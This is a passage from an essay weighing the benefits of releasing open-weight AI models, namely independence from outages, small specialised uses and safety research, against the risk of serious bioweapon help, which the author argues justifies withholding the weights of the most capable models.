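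The third benefit is independence. A hospital running an open-weight model on its own server would have been unaffected during the weeks in June 2026 when Fable 5 was unavailable. Its model would have been somewhat less capable, but a model three or six months behind the best is usually good enough for drafting letters or sorting invoices.

Not all of these arguments support publishing every model. The cassava app and the Māori speech models are small and specialised, so delaying the release of the most capable general models would not affect them. The arguments from independence and safety research give more support to releasing large models, because a hospital wants a capable substitute and researchers want to study the systems that might be dangerous. If a new model could give many people serious help with a biological weapon, holding back its weights seems to me more important than any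 of these benefits.
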